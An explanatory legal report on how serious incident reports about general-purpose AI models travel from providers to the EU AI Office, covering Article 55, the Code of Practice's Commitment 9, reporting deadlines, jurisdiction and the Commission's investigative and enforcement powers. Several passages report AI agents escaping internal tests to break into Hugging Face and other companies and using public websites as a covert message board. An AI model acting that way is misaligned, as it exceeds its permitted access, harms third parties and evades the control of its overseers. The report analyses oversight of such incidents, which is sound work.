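# What happens to serious incident reports on general-purpose AI after they reach the EU AI Office

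## Who reports, who receives, and what it means to intervene

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules concern particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the large general-purpose models that many such products run on, and puts extra duties on the companies behind the most capable ones. Those companies must test their models, secure them against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

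The Act's term for such a company is "provider", meaning whoever develops a model or system and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers both inside and outside the Union, so a company in San Francisco that sells access to its model in Europe has the same duty as one in Paris.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms: death or serious harm to a person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment.

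### Models, systems and the authority for each

A general-purpose AI model performs many different tasks competently, and developers can build it into many different products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. A model does very little until someone gives it an interface, instructions and perhaps access to the web or to a company's files. The model and these additions together form an AI system. ChatGPT is a system that contains a GPT model. An AI agent, which carries out a series of actions with little supervision, is also a system with a model inside. The model is like a car's engine, except that a single model can be in thousands of products at once.

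A model counts as a systemic-risk model when it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act uses the amount of computation as a proxy. Article 51, which appears in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The Commission can change that threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. It can also designate a model as a systemic-risk model itself, and the provider can request a reassessment no sooner than six months later. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current.

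Which authority is competent depends on whether the case concerns a model or a system. activeMind.legal's *Article 88* gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which covers models, and the Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office. A national authority may ask the Commission to use those powers but cannot use them itself.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed which authority supervises AI systems. Under the amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office has exclusive competence over a system when the same company or corporate group made both the system and its underlying model. It also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities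 supervise most other systems.

If ChatGPT malfunctions, the AI Office has jurisdiction over both the chatbot and the model. If a Spanish software company builds an insurance assistant on an OpenAI model and the assistant malfunctions, the Spanish authority has jurisdiction over the assistant and the AI Office over the model. National authorities still supervise businesses that only use a system, unless those businesses belong to the provider's group.

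Even where one company made both the model and the system, national authorities still supervise systems in critical infrastructure, systems tied to products under EU safety law such as medical devices, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The exception for critical infrastructure matters most here, because disruption of that infrastructure is one of the harms that make an incident serious. If a model company sold its own system for running a power grid and the system caused a lasting blackout, the AI Office would supervise the model, a national authority would supervise the system, and each would need facts that the other held.

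The Act defines a serious incident as an event involving an AI *system*, but the Chapter V duty to report it falls on the provider of a *model*. That provider may not have built the system, may not run it, and may hear of the harm late or from a customer. Article 3 also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and according to recital 97, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the model duties start once the model is on the market. It is therefore less clear whether a provider must report a laboratory accident with an unreleased model than the same accident with a product on sale.

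### The bodies that might receive a report

Under Article 3, the AI Office is a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and every reference to it means the Commission. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

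Two advisory bodies work alongside the AI Office, and neither can give orders to providers. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and, according to Marcelin, only advises and coordinates. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, who had recently held their first meeting when the European Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) in August. The panel's one function that bears directly on incidents is its power to alert the AI Office to systemic risks under Article 90, which Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists among the supervision rules.

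"National competent authority" covers two kinds of office. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems before sale, and it has little obvious use for incident reports. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can obtain documentation, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties. When a provider reports to a national competent authority, it therefore makes sense to send the report to the market surveillance authority.

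Each country must also name one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. *Single Point of Contact*, from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes this office as the central contact for the AI Office and for the authorities of other member states. The deadline for designating authorities was 2 August 2025. Seven months later, Marcelin found eight of the 27 contact points on the Commission's list. The list includes a consumer protection office in Latvia, communications regulators in Lithuania and Cyprus, the data protection commission in Luxembourg, and a government minister in Ireland. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires all national competent authorities to have permanent staff who understand AI, data protection and cybersecurity in depth. Offices with such different histories probably did not all start with that expertise.

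The cybersecurity bodies come from other legislation, and none of them appears in Marcelin's survey of who enforces the AI Act. ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, advises governments, supports cooperation between national teams and collects information on threats. It does not supervise companies. National computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) receive notices of cyber incidents, warn others who may be exposed and help victims recover. The national cyber authorities operate under NIS2, the EU directive that requires essential and important organisations, such as energy companies and hospitals, to report significant cyber incidents. They can inspect and penalise these organisations.

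The "competent authorities" under NIS2 are distinct from the "national competent authorities" under the AI Act, and a report to one does not automatically reach the other. A single agency can still have a role under both laws. Italy, for example, chose its National Cybersecurity Agency, which also houses the national CSIRT, as its contact point for the AI Act. Most of the other countries on the early list chose an office without a CSIRT.

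### "As appropriate"

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a provider of a systemic-risk model must track and document serious incidents. It must report the relevant information and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's preamble, covers the same duty without the qualification "as appropriate", so the provider should report "to the Commission and national competent authorities".

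"AI Office" and "Commission" are the same recipient in law, so that difference is only one of wording, but the recital and the article differ in substance on national authorities. Under the recital's wording, national authorities would receive every report. Under the article's wording, someone must judge whether reporting to them is appropriate, and the provider makes that judgment first because the sentence is addressed to the provider. Article 55 provides no test for this judgment. It also doesn't specify whether the report should go to the authority in the country where the harm occurred, the one where a foreign provider has its legal representative, or the authorities in all 27 member states. The Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that most of the relevant providers have signed, adds its own reporting commitment.

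The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a preamble has no binding force, so an article prevails over a recital that conflicts with it. A recital can still help to interpret a vague phrase such as "as appropriate". A national authority could reasonably argue that recital 115 makes a report to it the normal case, and that a provider needs a reason to leave it out. That is a decent argument about what the law intends, but it would be a weak basis for a fine. The Digital Omnibus could have settled the point, but its 43 numbered amendments to the Act left Article 55 unchanged.

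Both texts concern what the provider sends, and neither obliges the AI Office to forward anything. A national authority can therefore learn of an incident either directly from the provider or through onward routing, where the first recipient passes all or part of the report to another public body. Onward routing needs a separate legal basis elsewhere in the law. It must also respect the Act's confidentiality rules, which Article 55 applies to everything the authorities obtain under that article, including trade secrets. ENISA, the CSIRTs and the NIS2 authorities appear in neither text, so they can learn of an incident only through onward routing or under another reporting duty.

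### Learning, investigating, ordering, containing

A public body that hears of an incident may be able to do as many as four things about it.

A body that receives a report can warn others about the incident, and it must know about an incident before it can do anything else. It can investigate by demanding documents, questioning staff or testing the model. It can order the provider to act, for example by adding a safeguard or taking the model off the market. It can also contain the harm itself by blocking the traffic, cancelling stolen passwords or disconnecting the affected machines.

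In July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers, Soares reported. During such an intrusion, whoever runs the agent can switch it off, and the victim can block its access. A regulator with strong legal powers but no access to either side's machines can ask what happened and require changes afterwards, but the intrusion continues until one of the two companies acts.

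Supervisory power here means the legal authority to investigate and issue orders, enforceable by fines. Operational power means the ability to contain an incident within hours, which requires both the authority and the practical means to intervene on the provider's side or the victim's. Both depend on learning of the incident, which is not itself part of either power. A body can easily have one power without the other. For example, a CSIRT may help a hospital isolate an infected network on the night of an attack but have no authority to make an AI company change its model.

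An order to withdraw or recall is hard to classify. For AI systems, Article 3 defines a recall broadly enough to include disabling the use of a system that customers already have, and the European Commission lists withdrawal and recall among the measures it can request for models too. If the provider complied at once, such an order could end the harm as effectively as shutting the system down directly. It still counts as supervisory power here, because the Commission would first have to decide on it and the provider's engineers would have to carry it out. The Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice", and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. That approach is sensible for improving a company's risk management over several months, but poorly suited to stopping an agent that is currently inside someone else's network.

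Article 55 makes the AI Office the first recipient of serious incident reports, but does not specify who is told next, under which rule, or which of them can investigate, give orders or contain the harm.

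## What providers must report and how it reaches the AI Office

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a deadline in days, specify what a report must contain or provide a form. The Code of Practice sets deadlines and required contents for the companies that have signed it, and the Commission provides a template for the report. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers incidents. Meta is not on the list. A company that hasn't signed is still legally required to report, but it has more room to argue about what "undue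 delay" means.

### Commitment 9, measure by measure

Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security chapter contains the incident rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. Signatories commit to tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and to giving this work resources that match the severity of the incident and how far their model was involved.

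Measure 9.1 covers how signatories find incidents, which is difficult for a company whose model runs inside thousands of other companies' products. Signatories must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also consider other monitoring methods, such as anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) and watching public forums and known malware. Finally, they must make it easier for customers, users and other outsiders to report incidents to the company or the authorities by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

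OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, for example, offers a form for requesting model documentation or complaining about copyright. It sends anyone with "a security issue or incident" to the vulnerability disclosure policy, in which the company asks for an encrypted report. A security researcher would find that route familiar, but a hospital administrator whose AI assistant has given dangerous advice probably would not.

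Measure 9.2 lists nine items that a report must cover, to the best of the company's knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the material that shows how the model was involved;
6. what the company has done or intends to do;
7. what the company recommends that the authorities do;
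8. a root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed;
9. related patterns from the company's monitoring, which can include data on near misses.

The initial report needs only the first seven items. If the company lacks some of the information, it must record the gap, so it can't delay the report because its investigation is unfinished. It may redact a report only as far as other EU law requires. Only the seventh item asks for the company's view on what should happen next, and a company could use it to suggest that the AI Office warn a particular country or industry. The Code does not require the AI Office to follow or answer the suggestion.

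Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines for the initial report, which depend on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Latest date for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
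| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

These periods run from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be long after the harm began. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network on 1 June and the provider discovers its model's role on 20 June, the initial report is due by 25 June. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The Code does not define the "exceptional circumstances" that can excuse a late one.

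These deadlines are outer limits, and under Article 55 a provider that can report sooner should do so. An intrusion by an AI agent can end within hours, so it would probably be over before the AI Office heard from a provider that took the full five days. The AI Office's ability to help during an incident therefore depends heavily on how far ahead of the deadline the provider chooses to report.

After the initial report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The company largely controls when that 60-day period starts, because under the Code's glossary an incident is resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. An incident that stays open for six months would produce an initial report, about six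 updates and a final report up to two months later. The root cause analysis might appear only in the final report. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting periods, the company can combine them, but it must meet the deadlines for the first incident.

Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep their records for at least five years from the date of the record or of the incident, whichever is later. The chapter's preamble explains that record-keeping has to start before anything goes wrong because, by the time a company hears of an incident, the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten. It also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this principle with how personal data breaches are reported under EU law, where a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but expresses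 doubt that the principle will hold in practice.

### "As applicable"

Wherever Commitment 9 names the recipients of a report, it lists the AI Office "and, as applicable," national competent authorities. Article 55 uses "as appropriate" instead. The difference may be accidental, but the phrases have slightly different meanings. "As appropriate" calls for a judgment about whether a national authority should be told. "As applicable" is closer to "where some other rule requires it", and on that reading a signatory could report only to the AI Office unless it found such a rule. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy defines "appropriate" but not "applicable".

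The Code does not name anyone to decide the matter, so the company decides first, as it does under Article 55. The AI Office might disagree when it reads the report, but the Code has no step for it to review the company's decision. Commitment 9 does not mention ENISA, the CSIRTs or the cyber authorities under NIS2. It also doesn't require the company to tell the victim, although the report must identify the victim.

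### The template and the upload

The Commission published its template for these reports on 4 November 2025. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the template was available as a PDF and a Word file and that the Commission expected it to make reporting more consistent. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires.

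An official deciding who else should hear about an incident would want to know where the harm occurred, who suffered it and which authorities already know. Commitment 9 covers the victim or affected group but has no item for the country or for other authorities the company has notified, so a template that follows it closely has no obvious place for either fact. A careful provider will still mention the country when it describes the chain of events, but the AI Office may have to read the narrative or call the company to learn, for example, that the harm was in Portugal and that the Portuguese cyber authority has been dealing with it for a week. act legal also noticed the lack of a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which one would expect with three stages of reporting.

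The Commission had already drafted a form that deals with most of this. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) opens with the name of the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred, followed by that authority's reference number and the type of report. The difference comes from the law. Under Article 73, which governs high-risk systems, reports go to the national authority for the place of the incident, so the form has to start with a place. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes those reports as an early warning system for market surveillance authorities. Under Article 55, reports go to a single office in Brussels, so the location of the incident is easy to overlook.

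Providers submit their reports through EU SEND, a Commission platform for confidential documents. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* require providers to use it for documents they owe the AI Office. Providers also use it to notify the Commission of new systemic-risk models, request reassessments and submit their safety frameworks, so an urgent report about a failing power grid arrives through the same channel as routine compliance documents. The platform serves the AI Office, and the Commission's instructions do not mention national authorities, so a provider that wants to inform one presumably has to contact it separately.

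There appears to be no public procedure for handling a report after it is uploaded. The Commission has issued technical guidance on submitting documents, but it has not announced how quickly someone must read an incident report, how the office ranks reports by urgency, whether anyone is on duty at weekends or who considers whether to inform another authority. It may have internal rules on these matters. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes answers from the AI Office that cover incident reporting and confirm that the office prefers dialogue to using its formal powers. The office's first response to a report is therefore most likely to be a conversation with the provider.

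### The threshold in Article 3(49)

This process starts only when someone concludes that an event is a serious incident. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI systems break out of their limits. EU law restricts that freedom, but the provider still makes the first assessment. If it concludes that an event falls below the threshold, the AI Office receives nothing to check.

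Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms. The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad, since it can cover a chain of events in which the model played only an early part. Words such as "serious" make it uncertain, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes the Commission's consultation on guidance about these terms in autumn 2025. The Commission wrote that guidance for high-risk systems, but a model provider can apply it by analogy.

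The definition of a serious incident can fit models poorly, as the theft of a model's weights shows. If an intruder copies the weights from a provider's servers, no AI system has necessarily malfunctioned, nobody is hurt and no infrastructure stops working. The Code nevertheless sets a five-day reporting deadline for weight theft and other serious cybersecurity breaches. This category is not among the four harms in Article 3(49) or the Article 73 deadlines set out in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026).

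A signatory that did not report the theft of a frontier model would take a considerable legal risk. It could argue that the Code cannot create a new kind of serious incident, and this argument has some support because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. But weights that are very expensive to produce are property, and their theft arguably harms it. A breach that exposes personal data may also violate data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Under the Code's preamble, signatories should also interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a stolen frontier model is a very clear systemic risk. A company that has not signed the Code would have a stronger argument for not reporting a theft.

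Other events fall short of the threshold even on a generous reading. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents wrote to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. Hennis checked the incident against each harm in Article 3(49). Nobody died, no infrastructure stopped working, and no published account indicated a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Only harm to property was arguable, and posts on an abandoned wiki are hardly serious harm. This conclusion is hard to fault, though Hennis presents it as an inference from the text because no regulator has ruled on it.

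"Loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, is one of the four systemic risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. Agents that find their own way to exchange messages on other people's websites are useful evidence about that risk. It is therefore odd that only the damage an event has done counts under Article 3(49), and not what it reveals about the model.

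### Near misses

The Code classes some of these events as near misses, which it defines as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". An agent that obtained the passwords to a power company's control system and then stopped would be an example. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify a model's risks. A near miss can also oblige them to reassess their safety framework, the document that describes how they manage systemic risk. They do not have to file an incident report about a near miss.

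The AI Office can still learn of a near miss by two slower routes. One is the report a provider files after a later serious incident has already caused harm. The ninth item of that report covers related patterns, which may include earlier near misses, but the provider need not include this information in the initial report.

The second route is the Model Report, in which a signatory explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, and the Code gives near misses as an example. The company should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and must give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. A near miss might therefore reach the AI Office some weeks later, as part of a long document about the model's overall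 risks. If the company thinks its original explanation still holds, the near miss may never reach the office.

There are reasonable arguments against lowering the threshold so that companies must report every near miss within days. Companies that test their models hard will produce near misses constantly, and the AI Office's 38-person safety team could not read an urgent report on each. Companies might also test less aggressively if every alarming result went to a regulator. These arguments are weaker against requiring reports on only the worst near misses, or a brief monthly summary.

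### When the provider stays silent

If a company doesn't know about an incident or chooses not to report it, outsiders have a few ways to reach the Commission, though none works as an emergency line. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets a company that has built a system on someone else's model complain that the model's provider broke its duties, including the duty to report incidents. The complainant emails a signed form and receives a reference number, and the Commission examines the complaint in confidence. The Commission has said more publicly about how it handles these complaints than about how it handles incident reports.

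A victim of an attack by an AI agent can't use this channel if it hasn't built anything on the model. The European Commission's general complaint form covers AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence, but it excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, including a failure to report under Article 55. Complainants must state the country where the incident occurred, which providers don't have to give under Commitment 9. Employees and others with a professional connection to a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool anonymously. All of these channels depend on someone outside the company's management knowing what happened and choosing to report it.

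### Incidents during internal testing

The largest potential gap is harm caused by models that their developers are still testing. The July intrusion at Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during one of Google's tests. Soares also reported that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend in such cases.

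The doubt comes from two provisions of the Act. Article 3(63) excludes research models "before they are placed on the market", in the wording of the Future of Life Institute's copy. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before they reach the market. If a model falls outside the Act, its developer has no duty to report what the model does.

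In October, Euronews asked in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape from their testing environment. The argument that it does not is simple and rests on these two exclusions. The legislators wanted companies to be able to experiment before release without regulatory supervision, and they made no express exception for experiments that go wrong.

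Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Andrš (2026) goes further in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that the Act may cover even models a company never releases publicly.

The text gives the most support to the middle position. Both exclusions depend on the word "before". Once a model is on the EU market, further laboratory tests no longer take place before its release, so harm from them should be reportable. The Code supports this reading, because its glossary treats a model with different tools or fewer safeguards as a version of the same model. A company could not easily avoid the reporting duty by removing a released model's safety filters for a test and calling the result a new model.

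An unreleased model is much harder to bring within the duty. Recital 115, as reproduced on euaiact.com, refers to a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model", which suggests that the legislators had accidents during development in mind. But a recital cannot override an article, and development continues after a model's release, so the phrase could refer only to that later development. Article 2(8) puts "testing in real world conditions" back within the Act's scope, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and an agent that breaks out of a simulated network was never meant to operate outside it.

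Signatories have promised to track and report incidents along the entire lifecycle, which the Code's preamble describes as including development before release. A signatory could object that the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so the research exclusion still applies. The promise probably still matters to a company that wants the AI Office to accept its compliance with the Code, but it is a weaker basis for a penalty than a clear duty in the Act.

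Two identical break-ins could thus have different legal consequences if one company was testing a released model and the other an unreleased one. This is a poor distinction, since the unreleased model is likely to be more capable and less familiar to outsiders. Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. A developer that relied on the research exemption could have said nothing, leaving the AI Office to learn of the break-in from the victim or the press.

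## What the AI Office can do with a report

A report under Article 55 does not by itself start any procedure. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to open a case, answer the provider or decide anything by a particular date. Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission powers over model providers, Article 94 gives those providers procedural rights, and Article 101 sets the fines. The Commission can use the same powers if it learns of an incident from a victim or a newspaper.

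These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. However, according to the law firm WSGR, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply with their duties. Until then, such a model could cause a serious incident without its provider having to report it to the AI Office. Frontier companies replace their best models every few months, so the most capable models are quickly coming under the reporting duty, but an older model can stay in a customer's product for years.

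### Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act gives the European Commission its mildest power. The Commission can demand the documents that a provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider has complied with the Act. After an incident, that could include the logs of an agent's actions or the messages in which staff first discussed them.

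The Commission can ask for information only when it is assessing compliance. Asking which safeguard failed clearly qualifies, but a question meant only to help a victim expel an intruder fits the wording poorly. Many of the same facts would serve both purposes, though.

Each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information is required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Act sets no minimum or maximum for the deadline, so the Commission could ask for an answer within a day. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets detailed rules for evaluations and fining proceedings, allows an extension if the provider gives good reasons before the deadline passes. It also starts time periods on the next working day, so if the Commission sent a request on a Friday evening and allowed one day for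 the answer, that day would apparently be Monday.

A provider risks a fine if it ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer. By early December 2026, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic about that year's incidents, a spokesperson said (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Access to the model

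If documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office, after consulting the AI Board, to evaluate a model either to assess the provider's compliance where the answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. Investigations of systemic risks cover only systemic-risk models, but they don't require an earlier information request. A warning from the scientific panel can prompt an investigation, but the office can also start one without a warning.

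The provider must then give access through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) or other technical means, including source code. Under the implementing regulation, access can extend to the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's own employees can access. Evaluators may be able to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. The Commission sets the deadline in its decision, and a provider that refuses access can be fined.

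With that much access, the AI Office would come close to having direct control of the provider's machines. An evaluator might even observe a rogue agent while it is running. But the access must serve the evaluation's purpose of assessing compliance or investigating risk, and Article 92 does not authorise the evaluator to shut the agent down.

Arranging an evaluation also takes time. The Commission must specify the tools and conditions of access, and if it uses outside experts it must check their independence and security. It can avoid a selection procedure by keeping a standing list of experts or appointing members of the scientific panel directly. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's power to impose fines, in force since August, should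 shorten such negotiations, but they will probably still take more than a few hours.

### Measures and commitments

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measures that the Commission can "request" where necessary and appropriate. Despite the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

1. The provider must take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54.
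2. The provider must reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".
3. The provider must restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item covers Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and the representative that a foreign provider needs in the EU. It leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission therefore can't use the first item to order a company to file an overdue incident report. The omission matters little for overdue reports, because the Commission can get the same facts through Article 91 and fine the company for the missing report.

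The omission matters more for safeguards. If the Commission wants a company to isolate its test machines from the internet, the natural basis for the request is the second item, which requires an evaluation first. Recital 164, which Springlex reproduces, describes the power to request measures more broadly, as a way to enforce "the obligations" in general. A recital can't create a power that the article leaves out, but this one would help the Commission argue for a broader reading of the article.

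Withdrawal has no such precondition, so on the text alone, the Commission needs less to take a model off the market than to order a better safeguard for it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) treats withdrawal as the last and most extreme step in a sequence that begins with requests for documents. A cautious regulator would follow that sequence, and a court would ask whether a lighter measure could have worked. But the sequence is mostly a matter of practice, and the Commission could go directly to withdrawal in an emergency.

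Before any of these steps, the AI Office may hold a formal "structured dialogue" with the provider, though this is optional at every stage. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it differs from the technical compliance dialogues that the office has been holding since 2025; those need no particular suspicion, and the office plans to continue and perhaps intensify them.

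During a structured dialogue about measures, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer to address a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

Commitments could be useful in an incident because the Commission would not need to finish an evaluation first. A company that had just lost control of a test agent could offer that same day to keep its test machines offline until it had fixed the problem. But the offer has to come from the company. The sanction for breaking a commitment is also less clear than it should be. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen a closed case. However, Article 101 punishes failure to comply with a measure "requested" under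 Article 93, and a company could argue that it volunteered its commitment without a request.

### The right to be heard

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU's general law on checking products. The authority must state the exact grounds for any measure and explain how the provider can challenge it (EUR-Lex, 2024). Before acting, it must give the provider at least ten working days to respond.

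The authority can skip the prior hearing if a measure is too urgent to wait for one, on grounds of health, safety or another public interest that the relevant law protects. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This exception makes a fast order possible. The later hearing protects the company if the Commission misreads a confused first report, since the company can quickly explain what happened.

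### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single maximum fine of 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

The maximum fine is the same on all four grounds: infringing the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access for an evaluation. A company can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. The figure may come from Article 99, which sets it for companies that mislead national authorities. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing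 a request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", which matches Article 101.

A company therefore cannot lower its maximum fine by withholding the logs of a serious incident. If the logs would prove a breach, the 3% maximum applies both to the breach and to the refusal to provide them.

Fines come too late to stop an incident. Before imposing one, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Its draft had allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, had asked for at least four weeks. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

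A penalty that grew every day would put more pressure on a company ignoring an order than a single fine would. Article 101 uses the phrase "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for calculating the amount, and the implementing regulation repeats it, but the sentence that gives the Commission its power covers only fines. The Commission would take a legal risk if it imposed a daily penalty on that basis.

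### How soon the first order could come

Before it opens fining proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures against a model provider, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that evidence points to a breach before a full investigation. Articles 91 to 94 contain no interim measure by that name. The Commission created this power in Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

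The second condition could be a problem in an emergency, because an accident does not prove that anyone broke the law. A provider might have tested its model properly, secured it well and reported on time, and an agent might still have escaped. The Commission would have to find an apparent breach, such as an inadequate risk assessment, while the facts were still coming in.

CCIA Europe objected to the draft of Article 5(3) in April 2026. It argued that EU law grants such powers only over AI systems, and that an implementing regulation can't add powers to the law it implements. The Commission kept the provision. The objection is serious because the regulation rests on two articles of the AI Act that let the Commission set out arrangements for evaluations and "procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings, and an emergency ban is hard to class as a procedural safeguard.

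Even if a court struck out Article 5(3), the Commission could still restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93, and the urgency exception that applies through Article 94 would allow it to do so before hearing the company. Article 93 doesn't require an apparent infringement. Article 101 also clearly provides a fine for disobeying a measure under Article 93, but not for disobeying an interim measure under Article 5(3). In a careful emergency decision, the Commission would probably cite both Article 5(3) and Article 93.

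| Step | What the Commission needs first | Shortest wait the law allows |
|---|---|---|
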